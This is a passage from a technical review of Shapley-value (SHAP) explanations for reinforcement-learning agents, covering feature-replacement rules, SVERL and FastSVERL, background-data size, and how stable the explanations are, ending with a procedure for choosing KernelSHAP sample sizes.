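Zhang and colleagues applied SHAP to emergency control of power systems in two papers, published in 2020 and 2021. Beechey and colleagues classify both papers as explanations of a value function and say they aim to explain reinforcement learning in that application. SHAP values for a value function support a narrower claim, that certain features raised or lowered the estimated return. If low voltage had a large negative SHAP value, for example, the agent might be responding to the voltage, or low voltage might just be a sign of a bad situation. An operator who wants to know why the agent took a particular action would need SHAP values for the action.

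The third application is a teaching example from ASSUME, a software framework for simulating electricity markets. ASSUME's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Tutorial* trains an agent that sells the output of a large nuclear plant in southern Germany. The agent observes 38 features: twelve hourly forecasts of net demand, twelve hourly forecasts of price, twelve past prices, the plant's previous output and its marginal cost. It sets two prices, one for the minimum output the plant must always produce and one for the flexible output above it.

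The tutorial applies KernelSHAP to the network that sets these prices, so it explains behaviour. It plots the two bids separately. After 15 training episodes, the price forecast for seven hours ahead is the most important feature for both. A higher forecast raises the bid for the minimum output and lowers the bid for the flexible output, a difference that a signed average over the two bids would have hidden.

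The tutorial's main claim, that the plots show which features influence the agent's actions, matches what it computes. It also suggests market reasons for the opposite signs but labels them as speculation. The values are very small, which the tutorial attributes to the short training. The values provide no evidence that the forecast increases the plant's profit.

Two technical choices limit even the claim about actions. ASSUME takes its background data from the whole of training, including early episodes in which the agent acted at random, so the base value is the trained agent's average bid over all those situations rather than over the ones it now meets. The tutorial also installs SHAP version 0.50.0 and keeps its default limit of ten features, so each explanation of a bid gives at least 28 of the 38 features a value of zero, even if the agent uses them.

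### How far the criticism of earlier work goes

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues called earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning "incorrect or incomplete", with different objections to different groups of papers. They argued that explanations of a value function do not account for how the agent would act without a feature, and that explanations of discrete actions can average action codes into a value that does not correspond to any action. In 2025, they added that the 2019 traffic-light paper does not specify which distribution of states it averages over. They also objected that the SHAP package treats features as independent.

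The charge of incompleteness is fair if a paper uses SHAP values for actions to draw conclusions about success. It is weaker against papers that claim only to explain actions, such as the traffic-light study of 2019 and the ASSUME tutorial. SVERL itself includes behaviour as one of the things to explain.

Explaining a value function is also useful. For example, an engineer can use prediction values to investigate why a value network overestimates the return in some states. Prediction values can sometimes indicate good actions too. In a dice game from the 2025 paper, the agent may re-roll either of two dice and wins if their sum is at least 10 when the game ends. When the roll is 3 and 6, the 3 has a prediction value of −0.22 and the 6 has one of +0.23, and the best policy is to re-roll the 3. In every state of this game, a die has a negative prediction value exactly when the best policy re-rolls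 it. Gridworld-A shows that this pattern does not hold in general.

The value function determines behaviour for agents that choose whichever action has the highest estimated value $q(s,a)$. For these agents, an analyst can explain the difference between two action values rather than either value alone. In Gridworld-A, North is worth 8 and East 7 in the bottom row, and 9 and 8 in the middle row. The difference is 1 in every square, so both coordinates correctly receive a SHAP value of 0 for the agent's preference for North over East. The −0.5 for $y$ cancels because it applies equally to both actions.

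The SVERL papers don't test their method on a comparable application. Their largest example is a four-by-four game of Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states, and they judge explanations mainly by whether the results make sense, which is a weak test. For example, in 2023 Beechey and colleagues reported values for a simulated taxi and gave a plausible reason why its $y$ coordinate mattered more to the return than its $x$ coordinate. In 2025, they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two.

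The main practical argument for explaining actions rather than returns is that it takes less computation. Engelhardt and colleagues mention the episode return as an alternative target for their simulated robots, but leave it for future work because of the extra computation. The 2025 SVERL paper defines behaviour values for continuous actions but gives no worked example, and leaves a detailed treatment of continuous outcomes to later research.

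## Choosing what replaces a hidden feature

An analyst who hides a feature can use marginal or conditional replacement. Let $f$ be the output to explain, such as a torque, an action probability or a predicted return. In state $s$, the features in the set $C$ are known and those in $\bar C$ are hidden. Marginal replacement takes the hidden values from states $s'$ drawn without regard to the known ones:

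$$v_{\text{marg}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s')\,f(s_C,s'_{\bar C})$$

Conditional replacement uses only states that match the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,f(s')$$

In both formulas, $p^\pi$ is the state distribution. The rules agree if the features are independent. They also agree when all features are known and when none are, so the SHAP values have the same total under both rules and differ only in how that total is divided among the features.

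KernelSHAP takes all the hidden values for one input from the same background row. This preserves correlations among the hidden features but breaks those between hidden and known features. Other methods draw each hidden feature separately, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this can change even the sum of the SHAP values. In its example, the model multiplies two binary features that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 with whole rows but 0.25 with separate draws. When both features are 1, the output is 1, so the SHAP values add up to 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate draws.

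### Impossible states

Suppose a robot's joint swings back and forth with position $\sin t$ and velocity $\cos t$. At one end of the swing, the position is 1 and the velocity is 0. If the analyst hides the velocity, marginal replacement keeps the position and draws a velocity from the whole swing. Two-thirds of the draws have a speed above half the maximum, although the velocity at this position is always 0. The correlation between position and velocity is zero over a full swing, so a correlation table would not reveal the problem.

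A neural network still returns a torque when its input is an undefined state, but if the agent never encountered a similar state in training, no reward influenced that torque. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional replacement mainly because, they argue, a change in output can't be interpreted if the policy has received an undefined state.

Choosing a replacement rule amounts to choosing an assumption about how the agent acts when a feature is hidden. In the example of the vehicle at the junction, Agents A and B both turn right, but the direction and the distance receive 0.5 and 0 for Agent A, and 0.25 each for Agent B. Beechey and colleagues present the two agents as different assumptions about how a vehicle acts when it can't read part of the sign, not as two trained networks.

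The vehicle meets only two signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles". Marginal replacement also feeds the policy "right, 2 miles" and "left, 10 miles", which don't exist. Let $r$ and $l$ be the probabilities that the network turns right at these two invented signs. The marginal values for the right turn at the first junction are then

$$\phi_{\text{direction}}=\tfrac14(1+r-l),\qquad \phi_{\text{distance}}=\tfrac14(1+l-r).$$

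A network that follows the arrow has $r=1$ and $l=0$, which gives Agent A's values of 0.5 and 0. One that follows the distance has $r=0$ and $l=1$, which gives 0 and 0.5. Conditional replacement never uses the invented signs, so it gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both networks, as for Agent B.

The two networks drive identically on every real sign. Marginal values reveal a difference between them that affects driving only if an unfamiliar sign appears, perhaps because the map changes or a sensor misreads a number.

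### The same network with different values

Conditional values depend on how features vary together as well as on the policy. For example, a policy might output the position $p$ and ignore the velocity $v$. Both features are standardised and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and both equal 1 in the state to be explained.

The average output is 0 with nothing known and 1 once $p$ is known, whichever rule the analyst uses. The rules differ only when $v$ alone is known. Marginal replacement then draws $p$ from its whole distribution, which has an average of 0. Conditional replacement uses the average position among states with $v=1$, which is $\rho$. The conditional values are

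$$\phi_p=\tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-\rho)\big]=1-\tfrac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_v=\tfrac12\big[(\rho-0)+(1-1)\big]=\tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

| Replacement | Correlation | Value of position | Value of velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | any | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Conditional | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Conditional | −0.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

If the same network controlled a robot in two fluids, and the thicker fluid reduced the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2, the velocity's conditional SHAP value would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. An analyst might conclude that the policy relied less on velocity in the thicker fluid, although its weights were the same in both fluids and it never used velocity.

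Marginal values also depend on the state distribution. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) note in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that for a linear output, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the robot spent more time on one side, so that its average position rose from 0 to 0.5, the marginal value of $p$ would fall from 1 to 0.5.

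With a nonlinear output, correlations between features can affect even marginal values. If the output is $p\times v$, its average over all states is $\rho$, and each feature has a marginal value of $(1-\rho)/2$, which is 0.1 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.4 at a correlation of 0.2. SHAP values therefore depend on both the policy and the set of states, so they can change if the analyst explains one agent using states that another visited.

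### Observations that contain the past

Some agents receive several recent observations at once. Atari agents, for example, often receive a stack of the last few screens, because a single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Features in a stack are highly predictable from one another. Marginal replacement could put the ball on the left in one screen and on the right in the next, which would imply an impossible speed.

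Conditional replacement avoids this but credits frames that the network ignores. For example, a policy might output the latest position, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the position one frame earlier. The formula above then gives 0.51 to the latest position and 0.49 to the earlier one. The analyst can instead treat all copies of a feature as a single player and hide them together, but the explanation then no longer shows which frame mattered.

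The Mastermind agent of Beechey and colleagues observes 16 features that record the previous guesses and clues, with a special value for rows not yet filled. Marginal replacement could produce a board with a clue for a guess that the agent never made.

A policy with memory, such as a recurrent neural network, carries an internal summary of earlier observations from step to step. If the analyst hides the velocity only in the current observation, the summary may still contain the velocity from the previous step. The analyst can keep the summary fixed, treat it as another feature, or hide the velocity throughout the history and recompute the summary. Each choice gives a different characteristic function, so anyone who reports SHAP values for such a policy should say which choice they made.

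### Finding states that match

Conditional replacement needs the state distribution of the agent's current policy, which changes whenever the policy does. Counting matching states in stored data doesn't work for continuous features. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a state in which every feature has a value that occurs nowhere else in the data. Once any feature is known, the only match is the state itself, so the first feature revealed receives the whole difference from the average output. Each feature comes first equally often across the possible orders, so all features receive equal values. Swimmer's angles and velocities would rarely repeat exactly. If a torque were 0.6 above its average, each of the eight features would receive 0.075, regardless of how the network used them.

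One remedy is to accept near matches. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten features. They got different attributions from the two tolerances and found no clear way to decide how large the tolerance should be.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* avoids explicit matching by training a second network to predict the policy's action probabilities from states with random sets of features masked. Several states may look the same once masked, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their action probabilities, which is the conditional value. The average is weighted by how often each state appears in the training data, so the data should come from the policy being explained.

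An experiment tested this on a Mastermind game with eight features and 53 states, which is small enough to calculate the exact values. The second network was most accurate when it learned from states that the final policy visited. It was less accurate when it learned from states stored during the agent's training, many of which came from earlier policies. Giving more weight to stored actions that the final policy was more likely to take reduced the error but did not remove the gap.

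This is direct evidence from an agent, but only from one small game with discrete features. For continuous state spaces, the same paper calls approximating the state distribution a key challenge, because stored experience covers a high-dimensional space only sparsely. More background data makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from using data from the wrong policy.

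### Why SVERL averages instead of retraining

Retraining would avoid the need for replacement values. Beechey and colleagues note that the original approach for supervised models was to train a separate model for every set of features. For Swimmer, that would mean training 255 more agents. Besides the extra computation, Beechey and colleagues object that training may fail to converge when the agent observes too little of the state. Even if training succeeds, the new agent has solved a different problem. If the original policy was poor, or was not learned from rewards at all, the new agent may act quite differently from how the original would act with missing information.

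Beechey and colleagues also reject filling the gap with a special value that means "unknown", because an agent that never saw this value in training has not learned to treat it as missing information. Wäldchen and colleagues trained agents with masked features in 2022, but limited how many they masked at once to keep learning stable. Beechey and colleagues object that some features may matter only when many others are missing.

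SVERL's averaging works for any policy and needs no further training, but it assumes that the agent doesn't adapt to the missing information. The sign at the second junction was worth 5 points of return only because this vehicle turns at random when it can't read the sign. A vehicle trained without signs at these two junctions could learn to turn left at both, which loses no return at the first and is correct at the second, so the sign would be worth nothing to it. The 5 points measure how much return this vehicle would lose if its policy stayed the same, not how much vehicles in general need the sign.

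The average also assumes that the agent makes the best use of what it still observes. A robot whose velocity sensor fails won't necessarily do this. Its network might receive a zero, the last valid reading or noise, and respond in a way that neither replacement rule predicts. An analyst studying a particular fault should give the policy the values that fault would produce.

### The dispute over unused features

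Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement using the example of a function whose output is $x_1$. A second feature, $x_2$, always equals $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The function never uses $x_2$, but when both features are 1, conditional replacement gives $x_2$ a SHAP value of 0.25, while marginal replacement gives it 0.

Lundberg and Lee used marginal replacement only as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues consider it the correct definition, whether or not the features are independent. They ask how a program's output changes when someone sets some of its inputs and leaves the others alone. This question is about the program rather than the world that produced the inputs, so they don't need to know how the real features affect each other.

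The experiments offered in support of this argument use linear functions and define a feature's true contribution as its weight times its difference from its average. Marginal values came much closer to this quantity than conditional ones, both for simulated normal data with three or ten features and for smartphone measurements of human movement. But marginal replacement gives exactly this quantity for any linear function, apart from sampling error, so the experiments illustrate the definition without providing independent evidence for it.

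Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a conditional explanation may make a model appear to violate a fairness rule that it follows. If the rule forbids the model from using a certain feature, the explanation may still give that feature a large value, even though the model ignores it. In their diabetes model, seven of the ten features had no effect on the output, yet conditional replacement gave them non-zero values.

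Some researchers prefer to replace hidden features with values from a single reference input, which ensures that features the policy doesn't use receive a SHAP value of zero. KernelSHAP does this when its background is one row of zeros. They concede that combining the original input with the reference can produce unrealistic inputs, and that the analyst must also choose the reference.

Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst includes. In the position example with a correlation of 0.8, the position receives 0.6 if the velocity is included and 1 if it is not. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a similar effect as a failure of linearity. They compare the values for $y^2$ and $x$, each treated as a function of one feature, with those for $y^2+x$. The values don't add up because the set of features changes. If $y^2$ and $x$ are both treated as functions of two features, $y$ receives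 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which matches the 13.25 it receives from $y^2+x$.

The main argument for conditional replacement is that it avoids impossible states. Beechey and colleagues credit this argument to a 2020 paper by Frye and colleagues, and add that a guarantee of zero attribution for unused features seldom applies because neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree.

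This answer is incomplete, because a feature the policy barely uses raises the same problem. If the policy in the position example outputs $p+0.01v$, and position and velocity have a correlation of 0.8, the velocity has a marginal value of 0.01 and a conditional value of about 0.41. The conditional value is defensible only as a measure of how much information the velocity provides about the output.

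The choice should therefore depend on the question being asked. An engineer who wants to know which inputs a network responds to should use marginal replacement and check how many of the states it creates are impossible. Someone who wants to know which observations would help them predict the agent's actions should use conditional replacement. If both are feasible, a large gap between the resulting SHAP values suggests that a feature's credit depends on its relation to other features.

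Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 against using Shapley values as measures of feature importance. The position example lends some support to this view, since two reasonable definitions give different answers about whether an unused feature matters. Beechey and colleagues make the more limited claim that Shapley values quantify contributions to a chosen target but do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. That claim is easier to defend, provided the analyst reports the replacement rule along with the values.

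### Causal replacement on a robot

Neither rule takes account of why features are correlated. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together needs causal context. A causal version of SHAP, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the characteristic function

$$v_{\text{causal}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(S)\mid do(S_C=s_C)\big].$$

Here $S$ is a random state, and $do$ means that someone sets the known features to their values instead of observing them. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for marginal replacement, but they change only the numbers that enter the program, so this doesn't affect the other inputs. In causal SHAP, the change takes place in the world, so moving a robot's joint also moves its gripper and changes the features that describe the gripper's position.

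In the position example, the causal values depend on why position and velocity are correlated. If velocity affects position, setting $v$ to 1 raises the average position to $\rho$, and the causal values equal the conditional ones. If position affects velocity, or something else affects both, setting $v$ doesn't change $p$, and the causal values are 1 and 0, the same as the marginal ones.

In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021), Remman, Strümke and Lekkas compared causal SHAP with KernelSHAP on an agent that uses a robot arm to move a lever to a target angle. They trained the agent in two simulators and then ran it on the real arm for 15 episodes. The agent's eight features were three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs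 moved the three joints and opened or closed the gripper.

Causal SHAP requires the features to be ordered from causes to effects. Remman and colleagues put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and the lever angle last. They explained three moments, in which the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. They used episodes without these moments as background data.

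Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles, while KernelSHAP gave more to the two distances. In the pulling example, KernelSHAP assigned the distances more than half of the total magnitude for three of the four outputs. The two sets of features contain much of the same information about the arm's position, so the methods divided credit for similar information differently.

Remman and colleagues conclude that causal explanations can agree better with human intuition, because the agent controls the joints directly and needs information about their positions. The evidence is weak because they had no correct values for comparison, and their ordering put the joint angles before the distances, which tends to shift credit towards the joints. In the grasping example, causal SHAP gave the lever's current angle the lowest value overall. They call this curious, since the lever's position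 should matter for grasping it, and suspect that some of its credit went to features earlier in the ordering.

Their software also forced them to include causal links that they knew or suspected were wrong. The target angle has no causal connection with the other features but still needed a place in the ordering. They also had to treat the joint angles as causes of the gripper opening, which isn't necessarily true. Still, the comparison shows that the replacement rule can change the explanation of a real robot's actions.

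A fixed ordering has a further limitation for agents, because their features affect one another in a loop. A joint's velocity changes its later position, the policy responds to that position with a torque, and the torque changes the later velocity. An ordering of features at a single moment leaves out this loop. Because the policy is part of the loop, retraining the agent could change how its features affect one another even if the robot stayed the same.

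## Estimating the values and measuring the estimation error

KernelSHAP's estimates contain some error because it uses a limited number of background rows and, when there are many features, only some of the possible feature sets.

Kernel SHAP runs the policy on every combination of a feature set and a background row. With the default budget of 2,102 feature sets and 1,000 background rows, explaining one Ant state takes about 2.1 million runs, and explaining 1,000 states takes 2.1 billion. Using 50 rows instead would cut the number of runs by a factor of 20, so it is useful to know how few rows are enough.

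### Background data in six control tasks

Engelhardt and colleagues measured this on six agents, one per task. They trained each agent with TD3 or TQC, two algorithms for continuous actions that limit errors in the estimated returns. In five tasks, the agent controls a simulated robot (Swimmer, Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant). In the sixth, LunarLander, it fires a main engine and side engines to land a spacecraft in a marked area.

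They then recorded 10 episodes of each agent, which gave 10,000 states for each robot and about 1,700 for LunarLander. They reduced these to a background of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 1,000 points, either by sampling states at random or by clustering similar states with k-means and keeping the centre of each cluster. They used each background to explain the same 1,000 states, taken from other episodes, and repeated every run five times.

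Their measure of error is the root mean squared difference from the SHAP values computed with 1,000 background points. They first divided the values for each command by that command's standard deviation, so an error of 0.1 means that SHAP values are typically off by a tenth of the command's usual variation. For backgrounds of $N$ points, they fitted these error laws:

| Task | Features | Algorithm | Error with sampling | Error with clustering | Errors at $N=50$ |
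|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | TQC | $0.53\,N^{-0.53}$ | $0.54\,N^{-0.83}$ | 0.067, 0.021 |
| Swimmer | 8 | TD3 | $0.38\,N^{-0.60}$ | $0.23\,N^{-0.97}$ | 0.036, 0.005 |
| Hopper | 11 | TQC | $0.50\,N^{-0.51}$ | $0.38\,N^{-0.71}$ | 0.068, 0.024 |
| Walker2d | 17 | TD3 | $0.42\,N^{-0.47}$ | $0.36\,N^{-0.64}$ | 0.067, 0.029 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | TQC | $0.23\,N^{-0.49}$ | $0.15\,N^{-0.57}$ | 0.034, 0.016 |
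| Ant | 27 | TD3 | $0.23\,N^{-0.44}$ | $0.12\,N^{-0.43}$ | 0.041, 0.022 |

The last column comes from putting $N=50$ into the two laws. For LunarLander, $50^{-0.53}$ is about 0.126, so the error with sampling is 0.53 × 0.126 ≈ 0.067. The error with clustering is 0.54 × 0.039 ≈ 0.021, less than a third as large.

All the exponents for sampling are close to −0.5, the value expected for an average of independent draws, so halving the error takes about four times as many points. The error falls faster with clustering, which Engelhardt and colleagues explain by saying that cluster centres represent the data better than random states do. This difference in rate shrinks as the number of features grows. For Ant, the two exponents are almost equal, and clustering reduces the error by a factor of about two regardless of the number of points.

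### How much five background points can show

Engelhardt and colleagues consider a background large enough if its error is substantially below the standard deviation of the SHAP values themselves. They found that five background points were sufficient in every task. In plots of the SHAP values against the features, only the results from a single background point stood out. The SHAP documentation suggests using either a single reference value or k-means for larger problems, and this result counts against the single reference value.

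The threshold is lenient. An explanation that gave every feature the same average value in every state would have an error equal to the standard deviation, yet it would reveal nothing about the policy. Estimates with errors well below the threshold contain some information about the policy but may still be unable to separate features of similar importance. According to the fitted laws, five random points give errors between about 0.10 and 0.23. If two features of a LunarLander state had SHAP values of 0.30 and 0.20, an error of 0.23 could easily reverse their order.

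Computation time grows with the amount of background data, but more slowly than the number of policy runs. Explaining 1,000 states took minutes for the smaller tasks and hours for the larger ones. For Ant, going from one background point to 1,000 only about tripled the time, presumably because part of the work doesn't depend on the background. Clustering added at most a few minutes, so Engelhardt and colleagues recommend it over sampling.

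The reference values also come from KernelSHAP, so the experiment measures whether the estimates converge, not how close they are to the true SHAP values. It also didn't vary the number of feature sets evaluated. The default budget covers every set for LunarLander, Swimmer and Hopper, but only about 1.6 per cent of them for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and a far smaller share for Ant.

Engelhardt and colleagues don't specify whether they sampled or clustered the 1,000 reference points, but the fitted laws suggest that they used a separate reference for clustering. In Swimmer, 100 cluster centres have a measured error of about 0.003. According to the sampling law, 1,000 random points would have an error of about 0.006, and clustered values could hardly lie closer than that to a randomly sampled reference. If both the estimate and the reference used cluster centres, the measured error would omit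 any error common to both.

Clustering can cause such an error because a policy's output at the centre of a group generally differs from its average output over the group. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of the states and 1 in the other half, and the output is the square of the feature. The average output is 1, but the output at a single cluster centre of 0 is 0. Smaller groups reduce this error.

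### Repeated explanations of the same prediction

Studies of supervised models show how estimation error affects individual explanations. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), Yuan and colleagues used hospital records to test different background sizes. The variance of the SHAP values for age fell from 153 with 100 background points to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of points, a tenfold increase should divide it by 10. It fell by a factor of 14 for age, 5 for heart rate and 21 for chloride, which roughly agrees with the sampling law found for agents.

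SHAP values averaged over many inputs can be much steadier than those for a single input. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of slag-based binders, compared background datasets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 points. Feature importances and their ranking hardly changed across these sizes. Stable average importances are therefore weak evidence that the explanation of any one decision is stable.

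*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines individual explanations in detail, but only for supervised models, not reinforcement-learning agents. It uses four datasets, covering income, diabetes and two kinds of credit risk, with 8 to 16 features each. It tests five types of model, ranging from decision trees to a transformer network.

To isolate the explainer's randomness, they kept the trained model and the input fixed and drew 100 background rows with each of five random seeds. They then compared all ten pairs of runs for every input. In a separate test, they fixed the explainer's settings and changed the training seed.

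One measure was the straight-line distance between two lists of SHAP values, and another was whether the three strongest features were the same. Simulations of random explanations set the threshold for a large difference. For distances, the simulation divided a fixed total randomly among the features. For rankings, it started from a common order and changed it at random. The resulting threshold for rankings was so low that any change in the top three exceeded it.

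The explanations seemed stable when measured by distance, since the share of comparisons above the threshold rounded to zero. But with the transformer and random backgrounds, the top three features differed in 24 per cent of comparisons for income, 28 and 49 per cent for the two credit datasets, and 30 per cent for diabetes. The strongest feature differed in 43 per cent of comparisons for *Give Me Some Credit*, the larger credit dataset, but in only 4 per cent for German Credit and 6 per cent for diabetes.

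A model gave one applicant in the German Credit dataset a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk. Across five explanations of that prediction, the SHAP value for the number of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and the feature's rank ranged from second to eleventh. No feature was among the top three in more than three of the five explanations. This applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five explanations.

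A small estimation error can swap the ranks of two features with similar SHAP values. The low errors that Engelhardt and colleagues report therefore don't show that the ranking of features in a given Swimmer state would stay the same with a new background sample.

Hwang and colleagues found that with more background data, the top three features differed less often between comparisons, but the differences did not always disappear. On the *Give Me Some Credit* dataset, the top three differed in 49 per cent of comparisons with 100 background rows and 19 per cent with 1,600. On the diabetes dataset, using all 313 training rows reduced the share to approximately zero. On German Credit, the top three still differed in about 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons with all 790 rows and either type of neural network, except when the researchers used k-means to choose the background.

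The number of feature sets probably explains this difference. The diabetes data have 256 possible sets, and KernelSHAP tried them all. German Credit has 65,536, and KernelSHAP tried at most 1,024 of them, so some randomness remained after the background stopped changing. Ant is more like German Credit in this respect, so a larger background alone may not make its explanations repeatable.

Limiting the number of features in each explanation can make SHAP values even less stable. For a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, Hwang and colleagues kept only the ten strongest in each explanation, the same limit that recent SHAP releases apply by default. On average, two runs shared only about five of those ten features. An analyst who keeps this default for Ant could find that a feature has a value of zero in one run and a substantial value in the next.

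Conditional replacement did not remove the randomness either. In a smaller test on the diabetes data, conditional estimates gave the same top three features in 84 per cent of comparisons, and marginal estimates did so in 77 per cent. The two estimators also used different numbers of samples, so the gap can't be attributed to the replacement rule alone.

Clustering with k-means, as advised, made repeated runs agree closely, but often on values that differed from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on *Give Me Some Credit*, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 89 per cent of comparisons when k-means was used, but in only 6 per cent when random sampling was used. Across the model types, k-means values were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-data values as those from random sampling.

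Hwang and colleagues say the clustered values measure a different quantity, since the compressed background defines a different characteristic function. But for an analyst who wants to know how an action differs from the policy's average over the states it visits, the discrepancy is an error. Clustering may cause larger errors for a decision tree, whose output jumps at thresholds, than for a smooth robot controller. The neural networks in the study also showed large discrepancies, but some of their reference runs gave slightly different model outputs, which makes those results harder to interpret. Neither study compared clustered values with values computed from an agent's full set of recorded states.

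### Learning to estimate the values of an agent

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from scratch for every state. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek introduced FastSVERL, which instead trains neural networks that can explain any state in one pass. They designed it for SVERL's explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

The first network, the characteristic model, is the one described earlier, which predicts the policy's output from partly masked states. The second network, the Shapley model, receives a complete state and an action and outputs an estimate $\hat\phi_i$ for every feature. It learns by minimising

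$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(v_s(C)-v_s(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

over many states $s$ and feature sets $C$, where $v_s$ comes from the characteristic model. This is the same weighted regression as in KernelSHAP, but one network learns the solution for all states. A final correction divides any remaining difference equally among the features so that the values have the right total.

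Estimating SHAP values for outcomes requires another network, which learns the expected return for each state to explain and each set of known features. It can learn from new episodes, in which the agent acts on reduced information, or from stored experience. In the small Mastermind game with eight features, the network learned faster from stored experience, but this method works only if that experience covers the states the agent would reach when acting on reduced information.

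Errors pass from one network to the next. If the characteristic model overestimates the output for a feature set, the Shapley model learns to explain an output that is too high. Beechey and Şimşek measured this effect by training each later network twice, once with exact inputs and once with the earlier network's estimates. In the small game, every network reached a mean squared error below 0.01, but those trained on estimates were less accurate.

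A squared error just below 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 0.1, which is large for one feature's contribution to a probability. If most of the true values were below 0.1 in magnitude, a network that always output zero could also meet this standard. The squared error would be easier to judge alongside the variance of the exact values.

Beechey and Şimşek also measured the estimation error in a Mastermind game with 15 features and more than 100,000 states, about the largest for which they could compute exact behaviour and prediction values. Errors were again low. In a separate grid task, reaching a fixed error took more training as the number of states grew, but adding features without adding states made little difference.

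They then trained the networks on three larger games with 24, 30 and 36 features, the last of which has at least 280 billion states. For explanations of behaviour, the characteristic model took 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the Shapley model 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase from the smallest game to the largest. Training therefore remained feasible and converged, but the accuracy of the explanations is unknown because exact values were not available. A low training loss for the Shapley model means only that it matches the characteristic model.

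The loss for outcome explanations rose from 0.16 with 24 features to 0.76 with 36. Returns cover a wider range in the larger games, so part of this increase may reflect the scale of the values. Still, good convergence for behaviour explanations does not imply equally good convergence for outcome explanations.

#### Data from older policies

If an analyst has only the experience stored during training, FastSVERL weights each stored state by

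$$w_t=\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)},$$

the probability of the stored action under the final policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. In a small gridworld, this weighting helped only when Beechey and Şimşek rescaled the weights to add up to 1 within each training batch. Without rescaling, the error was higher than with no weights at all. Capping extreme weights also made the estimates worse.

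These weights may not correct the state distribution. Suppose an old policy went left in some state with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the final policy reverses these probabilities. The weights are 0.25 for left and 4 for right, so their average under the old policy is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. The state therefore counts as much as it did without the weights, even if the final policy almost never reaches it. The same holds for every state in which the old policy could take all the actions that the final one might take. The measured improvement must come from something else, such as rescaling within small batches or actions missing from the stored data. New episodes with the final policy are a safer source of data where a simulator is available.

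#### Replacing the characteristic model with single samples

Beechey and Şimşek also tested a version without a characteristic model. When the Shapley model needs the output for a feature set, this version uses the policy's output at one random stored state that matches the known features. A single state gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many training updates. In the small Mastermind game, this version was as accurate as one trained on exact characteristic values, and it roughly halved the total training. It reduced training only slightly for outcomes, where estimating returns takes most of the computation.

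The single-sample version has to find matching states, which is practical with Mastermind's discrete features but not with Swimmer's continuous ones. For continuous states, Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of the state distribution, but that would again require an extra network, which would introduce its own errors. They did not test FastSVERL on continuous states or compare it with KernelSHAP, so there is more direct evidence for KernelSHAP on agents like Swimmer.

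### A procedure for choosing sample sizes

The following procedure for KernelSHAP combines these findings. Nobody has tested it as a whole on agents.

1. Run the final policy for at least 10 episodes to collect background states, and take the states to be explained from other episodes. Switch off the ten-feature limit.
2. Try every feature set if possible. The default budget is enough for up to 11 features. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight features, although they are exact only for the chosen background.
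3. Explain a small group of states with 50 random background points, and repeat this with five different backgrounds. Calculate how much each SHAP value varies between runs. A pilot is worthwhile because full repetition is expensive: a single run over 9,000 inputs took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor.
4. Decide which difference matters, and use the sampling law to choose the background size. Suppose that two features differ by 0.05 and that each value has a standard deviation of 0.067 between runs. If their errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.095. Reducing this to 0.025, half the gap, takes (0.095/0.025)² ≈ 14 times as many points, or about 720.
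5. If there are too many feature sets to try them all, keep the background fixed and double the budget until the values change by less than the chosen tolerance. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes ways to detect convergence and calculate confidence intervals automatically. With a fixed background, such an interval does not include the error from the choice of background.
6. Use clustering only after comparing it with the largest random background that is affordable. If the two disagree by more than random backgrounds disagree with one another, keep the random sample.
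7. Repeat the final calculation with several new backgrounds, and report the range of each value along with the background size, the selection method and the number of feature sets. If two features change places between runs, report them as tied.

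## Testing stability for one trained agent

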